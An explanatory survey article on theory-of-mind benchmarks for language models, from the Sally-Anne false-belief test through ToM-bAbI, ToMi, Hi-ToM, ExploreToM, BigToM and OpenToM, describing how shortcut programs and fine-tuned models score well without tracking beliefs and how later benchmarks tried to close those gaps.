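# Theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models, from ToMi to FANToM

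## False-belief tests and how a program can pass them without tracking beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and feelings to others and to reason from them. The term comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, and for decades researchers studied the ability mostly in animals and small children. More recently, computer scientists have begun to test machines for it. A theory-of-mind benchmark is a collection of short stories or conversations with questions about what a character knows, believes or feels, and a program is scored on its answers. Researchers designed ToMi (2019), BigToM (2023), FANToM (2023) and OpenToM (2024) after noticing that models could do well on earlier tests using methods that had little to do with anyone's beliefs. Each new benchmark was meant to prevent models from succeeding that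 way.

### The marble and the ice-cream van

Much of this work descends from a puppet play that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* to test whether children with autism can work out what somebody else believes. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble actually is. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) write in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* that children master such tasks at around age four.

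The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. These control questions check whether the child understood the events of the story. A child who never noticed Anne move the marble would answer "basket" to the belief question and be right by luck. But the same child would also answer "basket" when asked where the marble is now, and that wrong answer would show that the child had missed the move.

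The test depends on Sally being wrong. If she had stayed and watched the marble go into the box, her belief would be true, and a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. Sally's belief and the child's own knowledge lead to different answers only when her belief is false. Phillips and Norby, in *Factive Theory of Mind*, object to making false belief a general requirement, because another person's understanding of the world can differ from one's own without containing any false belief. For example, someone who has never heard what is in a box lacks a fact that others know but has no false belief about it.

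"Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it asks what one person believes. A second-order question asks what A believes that B believes, and the psychologists Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer wrote a story for it in 1985. Mary and John are in a park, where an ice-cream man tells them that he will stay until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then decides to leave and tells John that he is going to the church. On his way he runs into Mary and tells her too. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, since John does not know that Mary has heard the news. John and Mary both know where the man is, so a child who reports the man's true location, or Mary's own belief, will wrongly answer the church. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, report that children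 of six and seven can answer the second-order question, some years after they can answer the one about Sally.

### Stories by the thousand

*How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) rewrote the puppet play as text that a computer could generate in bulk. The format came from bAbI, a set of toy reasoning tasks from Facebook in which a program gets a few plain sentences about people moving around a house and must say where someone or something is. The paper tested an end-to-end memory network, a neural network that stores the sentences of a story and learns from examples how much weight to give each one when answering a question.

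In one experiment, Grant and colleagues trained the network on stories that state a belief outright (Sally believes the milk is in the pantry) and tested it on stories that give only the events. It passed when Sally's belief was false and failed when it was true, even though the true-belief story is easier for anybody who follows it. They suggest that the network had learned to find the sentence that contains both Sally and a container. In the false-belief test, this is the sentence in which Sally puts the milk away, and its container is the right answer. In the true-belief test, Sally has since watched Anne move the milk, so the same sentence gives the wrong answer. The network did much better once the researchers gave it a separate memory for each character, containing only what that character had witnessed. But they had marked by hand who witnessed what, and working that out is a large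 part of the task.

Nematzadeh and colleagues extended the idea to second-order beliefs and added the control questions. The resulting datasets go by the name ToM-bAbI. All their stories follow one of three templates. A false-belief story, with invented names, runs like this:

1. Ella entered the cellar.
2. Tom entered the cellar.
3. The apple is in the crate.
4. Tom exited the cellar.
5. Ella moved the apple to the barrel.

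The true-belief template leaves out line 4, so that Tom sees the move. The second-order false-belief template keeps all five lines and adds two more, in which Ella exits the cellar and Tom then enters it again. All containers in this world are transparent, so Tom, once back, knows that the apple is in the barrel. Ella has gone and does not know that he knows. Each template can come with any of four questions, which makes twelve combinations:

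| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the apple at the beginning? | crate | crate | crate |
| Reality: where is the apple really? | barrel | barrel | barrel |
| First-order: where will Tom look for the apple? | barrel | crate | barrel |
| Second-order: where does Ella think that Tom searches for the apple? | barrel | crate | crate |

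Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 10,000 examples and counted a network as successful only if it got more than 95% right across all the tasks. On an easy version, with one story at a time, every network's best run reached 100%. On a harder version, with several stories followed by a single question, the best runs scored between 82.4% and 94.3%, so none succeeded. Irrelevant sentences inserted at random lowered scores further. The relation network, which had the highest score, fell from 94.3% to 76.8%.

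Over repeated training runs on the easy version, the memory network usually got the second-order question right and often failed the first-order one, the reverse of what psychologists find in people. A likely reason is that the second-order answer is "crate" in both kinds of false-belief story, while the first-order answer differs between them. Nematzadeh and colleagues checked this by falsifying the answer key so that the first-order answer was also the same in both, and the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A system that tracked Tom's beliefs at all should find a false key harder to learn. They concluded that the networks could not keep track of inconsistent states of the world, and warned that even a good score on toy tasks like these would not be enough to establish reasoning.

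### A program that searches for "exited"

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, showed how right that warning was. They wrote a short program, with no learning in it, that answers every ToM-bAbI question from a few words and their order. It first checks which key word the question contains:

- With "beginning", it returns the location in the first sentence that mentions the object.
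- With "really", it returns the location in the last sentence that mentions the object.
- With "look", it checks whether "exited" occurs anywhere after the sentence saying where the object is. If so, it returns the last location given for the object before the *last* "exited". If not, it returns the last location in the story.
- With "think", it does the same, except that it stops at the *first* "exited".

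In the false-belief story about the apple, the word "exited" occurs only once, in line 4, after the apple's location in line 3. The question of where Tom will look for the apple contains "look", so the program finds the last "exited" and returns the last location before it, the crate, which is correct. The question of where Ella thinks that Tom searches for the apple contains "think", so the program stops at the first "exited" instead. This is also line 4, so the program returns the crate again, which is also correct. The two rules always give the same answer when a story has only one exit.

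The program's answers to the "look" and "think" questions differ in the second-order false-belief story, where Ella's exit in line 6 adds another "exited". For "look", the program now searches back from line 6, finds the move in line 5 and returns the barrel. For "think", it searches back from line 4 and returns the crate. Both answers match the answer key. The true-belief story has no "exited", so the program returns the barrel for both questions, which is also correct.

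The program never uses a name, and it keeps no record of who left, who stayed or who saw the apple move. Asking where *Ella* will look for the apple exposes this without any change to the false-belief story. The program returns the crate, although Ella has just put the apple in the barrel. ToM-bAbI does not include that question. Its first-order questions are always about the character in Tom's role, which is partly why such a crude program passes.

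The program scores 100% on both the easy and hard versions of ToM-bAbI. Le and colleagues also retrained three of the neural networks, which scored 100% on the easy version and between 90.7% and 94.9% on the hard one. These scores were somewhat higher than those Nematzadeh and colleagues reported, perhaps because the networks were tuned more thoroughly. Most of the remaining errors did not involve beliefs. On the hard version, the memory network answered 98.6% of first-order and 95.3% of second-order belief questions correctly, but only 71.9% of the memory questions, because it could store a limited number of sentences, which in a long story might not include the first mention of the object. Since the rule program answers every question correctly without tracking beliefs, the network's high scores on belief questions don't show that it tracks them.

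The regularity the program uses is a shortcut, meaning a feature of the test items that lets it answer correctly without tracking what any character knows. Le and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. They point out that neural networks have the capacity to learn the program's rules, but their result does not show that the networks did learn them. The falsified answer key and the odd failure on true beliefs are better evidence of what networks learn. The program's perfect score does show that no result on ToM-bAbI, however high, can count as evidence of reasoning about beliefs, so Le and colleagues built ToMi to replace it.

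### What a valid test would need

Psychologists were having a similar argument about their own tests. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tasks and judged that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state.

One requirement, called "non-merging", is that the respondent's own view must differ from the character's. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a television remote control. If you and I both think it is on the sofa, and you tell an experimenter that I think it is on the sofa, the experimenter can't tell whose belief you reported. The problem arises even with adults. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* (Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a girl's violin is moved while she is out of the room. Adults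 who knew where it had gone overestimated the chance that she would look there. A language model has no view of its own in this sense, but it receives the whole text, including the parts a character missed, and Kim and colleagues treat that as the equivalent.

The other criterion, "mentalizing", requires that no simpler process can explain success. Someone who hears laughter and says "joy" may have matched a sound to a word without representing a mind. In a written test, the simpler process is usually word matching. If the right answer closely resembles a conspicuous part of the story, a system can pick it out by that resemblance alone.

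According to Montgomery and colleagues, Quesque and Rossetti hold that false-belief tasks meet both criteria, while tasks that involve judging emotions from photographs of eyes or describing geometric shapes that move as if they had goals do not. This division may be too neat, because when Montgomery and colleagues gave a set of these tests to 207 adults, the moving-shapes test grouped with the false-belief stories, though most of the correlations between tests were very weak.

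ToM-bAbI's false-belief tasks do badly on both counts. Only three of the twelve cells in the answer table hold a belief that differs from reality, and a program that always named the barrel would fill half the table correctly. The rule program is a simpler process, and it covers every cell. A test that is sound for children can still be a poor one for machines, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) illustrate with the mirror test in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. A child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes that test by touching its own forehead on seeing its reflection. An engineer who knew the test could build a robot that raises an arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognizes itself, or that the test is worthless for children. Similarly, the networks trained on 10,000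 examples made from the same three templates as the test, while a child meets Sally and Anne without such practice.

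## ToMi: random stories and credit only for a whole story

The rule program could solve ToM-bAbi because every story followed one of three templates and had a single question. For ToMi, Le and colleagues replaced the templates with a random story generator and asked six questions about each story.

### One generator for every kind of story

In ToM-bAbi, only true-belief stories lacked the word "exited", which revealed their type. ToMi generates all types of story in the same way. It randomly picks two main characters, a room, an object and two containers, then has both characters enter the room and puts the object in one of the containers. The rest of the plot is also random. In the shortest plots, one character leaves and the other moves the object, in either order. In longer plots, the character who left then enters the same room again or a different one, and the move can come before, between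 or after the exit and the entry.

The generator tracks what each character believes and uses this to classify each finished story as true-belief, false-belief or second-order false-belief. Random plots do not produce the three types equally often, so Le and colleagues balanced them by rejection sampling. The generator discards any story whose type has already reached its quota and continues until all three quotas are full.

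The stories also contain noise. A third character may come and go, and up to two sentences may mention that somebody loves or hates some object. Here is a story of this kind, with invented names:

1. Nina entered the attic.
2. Omar entered the attic.
3. Ruth entered the attic.
4. The lemon is in the basket.
5. Ruth exited the attic.
6. Omar dislikes the scarf.
7. Omar exited the attic.
8. Nina moved the lemon to the drawer.

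Omar leaves before the lemon moves, so he has a false belief. If lines 7 and 8 are swapped, he sees the move and his belief is true, even though the story contains the same sentences. The table shows the right answers for both orders next to those the old rule program would return, with the program's mistakes in bold.

| Question | Right answer | Rule program | Right answer, lines 7 and 8 swapped | Rule program |
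|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the lemon really? | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Where was the lemon at the beginning? | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Where will Nina look for the lemon? | drawer | **basket** | drawer | drawer |
| Where will Omar look for the lemon? | basket | basket | drawer | drawer |
| Where does Nina think that Omar searches for the lemon? | basket | basket | drawer | **basket** |
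| Where does Omar think that Nina searches for the lemon? | basket | basket | drawer | **basket** |

In the original order, the program gives the wrong answer about Nina, who moved the lemon. ToM-bAbi did not include questions about the character who moved the object. In the swapped order, the first "exited" refers to Ruth, which makes the program answer both "think" questions incorrectly, although neither involves her.

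### All six answers or no credit

The program gets nine of these twelve answers right, and on ToMi as a whole it averages 77.5%. That is a lot for a program that ignores the characters. Le and colleagues therefore added a harsher score, which makes the control questions count. A story is correct only if the system answers all six questions about it correctly, and joint accuracy is the share of stories that pass:

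$$\mathrm{Acc}_J(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\;\prod_{q\in Q_s}\mathbf{1}(\hat a_q=a_q)$$

Here *S* is the set of stories, *Q_s* is the set of questions about story *s*, *a_q* is the right answer to question *q*, and *â_q* is the system's answer. The indicator **1** equals one when the two answers agree and zero when they don't, so a single mistake makes the story's product zero. The rule program gets no credit for either version of the lemon story, and its joint accuracy on ToMi is 36.5%.

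Le and colleagues also trained and tested three neural networks, the memory network (MemNN), the relation network (RelNet) and the recurrent entity network (EntNet), which is built to keep track of the state of the world as a story goes on. All figures are percentages:

| System | Average | Joint | First-order, true belief | First-order, false belief | Second-order, true belief | Second-order, false belief |
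|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule program | 77.5 | 36.5 | – | – | – | – |
| MemNN | 77.2 | 44.3 | 85.5 | 12.6 | 82.7 | 17.3 |
| RelNet | 86.0 | 57.4 | 96.4 | 10.4 | 95.4 | 17.8 |
| EntNet | 90.6 | 66.8 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 85.1 | 36.6 |

EntNet answered 90.6% of the questions correctly but got only 66.8% of the stories entirely right. If its errors were independent, it would have answered all six questions correctly in about 55% of the stories (0.906⁶), or somewhat fewer if some types of question are harder than others. The real figure is higher, so the errors must cluster in some stories. The stories it failed contained about 1.7 wrong answers on average.

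The split by belief type shows that the models struggle with false-belief questions. ToMi stories have two containers, so guessing between them would get about half of these questions right. MemNN and RelNet did far worse, presumably because they usually named the place where the object really was. EntNet's 55.0% on the first-order ones is roughly what guessing would give. These failures lower the averages only slightly because false beliefs are rare even in ToMi. Judging from MemNN's scores, only about a fifth of the first-order questions and a little over a quarter of the second-order ones involve a false belief.

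Le and colleagues conceded that more elaborate rules could solve ToMi, but thought those rules would have to take the characters into account. They also described success on ToMi as only a prerequisite for a full theory of mind.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

These networks had trained on thousands of stories like the ones in the test. A large language model learns from general text and can attempt the questions with few or no examples. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave ToMi questions to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with two to 24 worked examples in the prompt. The largest version answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly but only 55–60% of the belief questions, which had two possible answers each.

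With more examples, accuracy on true beliefs rose, peaked at four examples and then fell, while accuracy on false beliefs did roughly the opposite. Sap and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, a tendency to name the location mentioned last. A model that does this gets true-belief questions right without tracking beliefs. They also scored each question separately, so even the 60% is lenient by ToMi's whole-story standard.

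In March 2023 they added results for newer models, tested with no worked example in the prompt (zero-shot). GPT-4 got 59% of the belief questions right.

### Faults in the questions and in the answer key

Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct. When Sap and colleagues generated new stories with ToMi's code, they had to discard 824 of the 5,994 items in their evaluation set, about one in seven, because the official answer gave the object's real location when the character had a false belief. A system that tracks the character's belief correctly is marked wrong on such an item, and under joint scoring it then gets no credit for the whole story.

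Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, corrected the mislabelled second-order questions and also found that ToMi often leaves out which room a container is in. In one plot, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket, but the basket's room isn't given. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. The official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket.

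The researchers asked 20 people online this question. When the object was a hat and the new container a box, 80% gave the official answer, but only 20% did when the object was an apple and the new container a pantry. The sample is tiny, but the drop is large and easy to explain. A pantry is normally in a kitchen, where Ethan now is, so it is reasonable to think that he saw the apple arrive. Sclar and colleagues repaired the stories by adding sentences that state where each container is, such as "The basket is in the front yard."

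On the repaired stories, zero-shot GPT-4 correctly answered 83% of first-order true-belief questions and 73% of first-order false-belief questions. On second-order questions, it scored 64% when the belief was false but only 36% when it was true. True-belief questions should be easier, as they were for the 2019 networks.

### What a model learns from training on ToMi

Fine-tuning (further training an existing model on examples of one task) seemed to solve the benchmark. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, on 6,000 ToMi examples, after which it averaged 98.5%. They also trained Textual Time Travel (TTT), a variant of EntNet designed for theory-of-mind questions, which reached 92.3%.

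They then rearranged the stories into three new test sets, using only the kinds of action and the wording that ToMi already had:

- **Two rooms.** Two false-belief stories about the same pair of characters follow one another, with different objects and containers.
- **Three active characters.** One person leaves, a second moves the object while a third watches, and the third moves it again once alone.
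- **Four containers.** One person moves the object and leaves just after another comes in, and the newcomer then moves it twice more.

| Test set | GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned | GPT-3 Curie, not fine-tuned | TTT | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (repaired) | 98.5 | 47 | 92.3 | 76 |
| Two rooms | 51 | 37 | 49 | 58 |
| Three active characters | 68 | 39 | 65 | 62 |
| Four containers | 32 | 57 | 78 | 97 |

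The most damaging result is in the last row. Fine-tuning made GPT-3 worse at the four-container stories, although GPT-4 did well on them. A likely explanation is that the right answer in ToMi is always the object's first or last location. In the four-container stories, the person who leaves last saw the object in the second container, which is the answer to three of the four belief questions. A model that has learned to choose between first and last will get all three wrong. Sclar and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the scores do show that a model can get a near-perfect result on ToMi without a general method for working out who knows what, which Le and colleagues had hoped their random generator would prevent.

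The new stories are solvable. Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that keeps a separate record of each character's beliefs and gives the language model only the sentences that fit the relevant record. With this help, GPT-4 scored 100% on all three sets. But the program does the part of the task that theory-of-mind questions are supposed to test, much as the hand-marked memories did for the networks of 2017.

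A further variant, ParaphrasedToMi, keeps the plots and changes the wording. The researchers asked GPT-3 to reword each of ToMi's sentence patterns, removed the bad results by hand and ended up with 172 paraphrases of seven patterns. "Omar exited the attic" may become "Omar bolted from the attic", and "moved" may become "stowed" or "hid". TTT's average fell by 54 points, with losses on every type of question. The fine-tuned GPT-3 lost 40 points on false-belief questions and did about as well as before on the rest. Models not trained on ToMi also did markedly worse.

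The paraphrases may have caused some of this drop. One substitute for "entered" is "approached", which leaves open whether the person went inside and could see anything. But a few imprecise verbs are unlikely to explain the full 54-point drop.

### Hi-ToM: beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

ToMi stops at second-order questions. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the format to the fourth order, as in "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the pear is?" Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. In each chapter, everyone enters a room and then leaves one at a time, and each character can move the object before leaving.

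Suppose Ana leaves while the pear is in the chest, Ben moves it to the crate and leaves, and Cai moves it to the suitcase. The answer to "Where does Cai think Ben thinks Ana thinks the pear is?" is the chest, because Ana last saw it there and the other two watched her leave. In a one-chapter story without lies, the answer is always where the object was when whichever person named in the question left first went out. Someone who notices this can answer a fourth-order question without working through four layers of belief, but they still need to track who left when.

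Half of the stories also contain lies. After leaving the room, characters make false claims about the object, in public or in private. Under the assumptions listed in the prompt, a listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. The lies make the object's final location a poor guess, but the questions then partly test whether a model can apply an odd rule that ordinary readers wouldn't assume.

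Each question has 15 answer options, so guessing yields about 6.7% accuracy (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). GPT-4 scored highest of the four models that He and colleagues tested, with 58.1% when it gave only an answer and 59.9% when it also wrote out its reasoning step by step (chain of thought). They also adapted joint scoring, giving credit for an answer only if the model had answered all lower-order questions about the same story correctly. Joint accuracy fell from near perfect on questions about the object's real location to near zero on fourth-order questions.

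GPT-4 often seems to answer a simpler question than the one asked. Its fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 59.8% of the time, but the correct answers to the two questions match only 22.2% of the time.

GPT-4 may still be able to handle some nested beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that it performed at the level of adults on a different test of second- to sixth-order questions, each with two answer options. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 benchmarks and found that all those on which models beat people, including this one, lacked checks for patterns that only a machine might exploit. They also list Hi-ToM as having no human baseline, so nobody knows how well a patient adult would do on its stories, which average 26 lines, compared with nine in ToMi.

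### ExploreToM: a search for stories that a model fails

Hi-ToM's designers chose in advance how to make the stories harder. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a program searches for hard stories by testing them on the model being evaluated.

The program builds stories from a fixed set of actions. The researchers wrote code for how each action changes the world, each person's beliefs and each person's beliefs about the others' beliefs. For instance, when Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone in the kitchen knows she has gone, while everyone elsewhere still believes she is there. ToMi's actions are entering, leaving and moving an object to another container. ExploreToM adds moving an object to another room, changing its state (salting an apple, say), telling someone where something is, and chatting about a topic, in private or in front of everyone.

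ExploreToM also allows one-sided knowledge. In earlier generators, people who witnessed an event together always knew that the others had seen it too. In ExploreToM, Diane may secretly watch Beth salt the apple, so Beth doesn't know that Diane knows about the salt. Someone in the room may also be distracted and miss an event without the others noticing.

To find difficult stories, the program uses A* search, a standard method that always extends the most promising candidate. A half-finished story is promising if the model gets many of its questions wrong and the story is on course to meet conditions such as a given number of people. The program adds three actions at a time and tests the model on new questions before continuing. The right answers come from the coded beliefs, without any language model. In a check of 100 questions, human answers matched 99% of these answers.

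The search ran separately for 18 combinations of actions. On the worst combination, Llama-3.1-70B got 0% of first-order questions right and GPT-4o got 9%. These figures show how badly a model can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail on ordinary stories, because the program kept stories that the model failed. On the best combination, GPT-4o scored 77%. On a mixed sample of belief questions, it got 61% right on stories chosen to be hard for it, and 68% and 74% on stories chosen to be hard for two other models. Generating stories at random with the same budget and keeping the hardest, instead of searching, gave a set only two points easier for Llama.

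More surprisingly, the models did worse on questions that require only following the events of the story. Sclar and colleagues separated these questions, to which every character would give the same answer, from questions whose answer depends on which character is asked about. GPT-4o got 37% of the former right and 58% of the latter, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Much of the apparent failure to track beliefs therefore comes from losing track of where things are.

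ExploreToM can also produce training data. The researchers fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions with answers, after a language model had rewritten some of the bare plots as more natural stories. Accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM. The model had not trained on ToMi, which makes its 95% more impressive than the fine-tuned GPT-3's 98.5%. But ExploreToM includes every action in ToMi, so the test still resembled the training data.

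Accuracy on ToMi improved most when the training stories included many in which people's beliefs differ. Such stories are uncommon unless one looks for them. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from ToMi's three actions, only 13% to 32% of them, depending on the number of people and moves, contained even one question whose answer depended on the person. Ordinary text may also contain few such stories, which would help explain why models learn so little about false beliefs from it.

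Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. BigToM rose from 75% to 81% and OpenToM from 0.39 to 0.46 on its own scale, while FANToM stayed near zero, going from 0.3% to 0.2%. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to length, since its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model was trained on stories of at most 300. They did not test this by training on longer stories.

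## BigToM and OpenToM: controlling what characters see, want and feel

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children do. Later that month, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of the stories, and the same model got them wrong. Resolving this conflict would require tests that change one fact at a time, such as whether a character saw an event, and check that the model's answer changes accordingly.

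### The bag of popcorn

Kosinski's research assistants wrote 40 new stories, in case the classic ones were in the model's training data. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 99%. Each story also had a reversed version, here with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label, and the model had to answer all six questions about the two versions correctly to solve the task. A model that simply prefers one of the words therefore fails. But Sam's belief is false in both versions, so a model that always repeats the label gets every question about her belief right.

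Ullman changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label. GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence with "chocolate":

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The model did better on the transparent bag when the prompt was less direct. It completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" 58% of the time and "chocolate" 36%. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "basket". The old rule program made a similar mistake about the character who moves the lemon.

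A few hand-picked failures can't show how often a model fails, but Ullman argues that they should still outweigh a high average score. He compares the model to a machine that answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but can't do 213 × 261. Such a machine has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. Hu, Ullman and colleagues later attributed much of the wider disagreement to an unclear standard. Some researchers ask whether models behave as people do, while others ask whether they use the same computations to do so.

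In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski responded to the criticism by adding true-belief controls. In the new versions of the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Including the reversed versions, each task has eight stories and 16 questions, and a model must answer every question correctly to solve the task. GPT-3.5 fell from 93% to 20%, while the newer GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

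The larger number of questions can't explain a fall of that size. If errors were independent, a model that solves 93% of six-question tasks would solve about 82% of 16-question ones. The controls are the most likely cause of most of the remaining drop, but Kosinski also revised the original stories, which may account for some of it.

Ullman's transparent bag less clearly tests theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered such stories step by step and concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 answered correctly once the story said that the person could see through the material. They consider the original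 mistake a gap in common sense, and they designed their own benchmark, BigToM, to state what each character perceives.

### BigToM: one story in 25 versions

BigToM starts from a causal template, which is a plan of what leads to what in a story. What people perceive shapes what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together determine what they do. Here is a filled-in template, shortened, with a pair of actions invented for illustration:

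| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| Desire | Noor, a barista, wants to make a drink with oat milk for a customer. |
| Percept | She fills a pitcher with oat milk. |
| Initial belief | She believes that the pitcher contains oat milk. |
| Event | A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. |
| Percept of the event | Noor sees the swap, *or* she does not. |
| Action | She refills the pitcher with oat milk, *or* she makes the drink with what is in it. |

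GPT-4 filled 200 of these templates, writing one sentence for each part. The researchers then turned each set of sentences into 25 test items by choosing which sentences to include. Of these, 24 vary in which of three kinds of question they ask, whether the character sees the event, whether the story states the character's initial belief, and whether the event changes anything (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24). The 25th asks only what Noor believes at the start. The 200 templates produce 5,000 items in total.

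A *forward belief* question says whether Noor saw the swap and asks what she thinks is in the pitcher. The answer is almond milk if she saw it and oat milk if she didn't. A *forward action* question gives the same information but asks what she will do, so the model also has to infer her belief. For a *backward belief* question, the story describes her action instead of saying whether she saw the swap. If Noor refills the pitcher, she has presumably noticed the almond milk. If she makes the drink, she probably still thinks she has oat milk, though she might have noticed and decided that the customer wouldn't mind.

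The template also allows more variety than ToMi, where only an object's location changes. In BigToM, fog rolls in over a hiking trail, a heatwave wilts saplings and monkeys tear a fishing net.

### Two right answers for one point

Every false-belief item in BigToM has a true-belief twin, and Gandhi and colleagues give credit for the false-belief answer only if the model also gets the twin right. The forward belief questions about Noor show why:

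| Strategy | Noor sees the swap (almond) | Noor misses it (oat) | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the original milk | wrong | right | never |
| Always name the current milk | right | wrong | never |
| Guess at random | right half the time | right half the time | a quarter of the time |

GPT-3.5's results show that a high false-belief score can be misleading by itself. When the story stated the character's initial belief, the version that Kosinski had tested answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 27% of the true-belief ones, and it got both right for 25% of the pairs. Without the sentence about the initial belief, its true-belief score was 82%. The model seems to have repeated the stated belief even after the character had seen that it was no longer true.

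GPT-4 did much better. These are its zero-shot scores, in per cent:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Both right | True belief, initial belief stated | False belief, initial belief stated | Both right, initial belief stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99 | 98 | 97 | 91 | 99 | 90 |
| Forward action | 98 | 81 | 79 | 98 | 92 | 90 |
| Backward belief | 86 | 53 | 40 | 62 | 77 | 40 |

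Stating the initial belief made the forward belief questions slightly harder for GPT-4 too, but it helped with the action questions, presumably because the model had one less step to infer. On the backward questions, GPT-4 still answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly 40% of the time, though it became better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. Random guessing would give 25%. LLaMA-65B, which was much weaker on the forward questions, also reached 40% when the story didn't state the initial belief.

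People also find the backward questions hard. The 20 participants got 82% of the true-belief items and 72% of the false-belief items right, and Gandhi and colleagues attribute the errors to real uncertainty about what the character noticed. Because the two kinds of item were scored separately, people could have got both right in 54% to 72% of cases, depending on how the errors overlapped, which is still well above GPT-4's 40%.

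The comparison was slightly unfair to the model, since the participants had seen an example first. Given one example with written reasoning, GPT-4 got both right 65% of the time when the story stated the initial belief. But Gandhi and colleagues warn that a model can solve most of the items by copying the example's pattern of reasoning.

### A test written by the model that takes it

GPT-4 wrote the stories and also scored highest on them, which looks circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a story and answering questions about it are different tasks. When GPT-4 fills in the template, it is told to write separate actions for the new state and the old one. When it takes the test, it has to infer some of those facts because they are missing. Its low scores on the backward questions are consistent with this explanation.

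Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, also filled 30 BigToM templates, which gave 750 items. Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 2 had a noticeable advantage on its own stories. GPT-4 scored 85.8% on Claude 2's items and 86.1% on its own, while Claude 2 scored 70.8% on GPT-4's items and 67.5% on its own.

This is good evidence that models don't simply do better on stories they wrote themselves. It doesn't rule out a bias that the two models share, such as similar assumptions about what a typical person would do, because both filled the same template. Human judgments help here, since 200 survey participants rated BigToM's stories about as highly as stories by researchers, and higher than those in a large crowd-written benchmark. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items contain commonsense errors, though other researchers later found further faults.

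### OpenToM: people with reasons for what they do

Noor has a desire, but the coworker who swaps her milk has no particular reason to do so, and ToMi's characters move lemons without any motive. In *OpenToM*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took starting scenes from ToMi and gave the characters personalities, preferences and motives. This let the researchers also ask how one character would feel about what another did.

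Each OpenToM story has a *mover*, who moves an object, and an *observer*, who may or may not see it happen. A program assigns the characters' preferences and makes the mover considerate, inconsiderate or "negativistic" (wanting to make the observer uncomfortable). GPT-3.5 then proposes an action with a motive and turns the plot into a story. Human editors rewrote parts of 17.8% of the drafts, for instance where "grateful" might give an answer away. The benchmark has 696 stories, of which 596 are about 200 tokens long and 100 are longer ones written by GPT-4.

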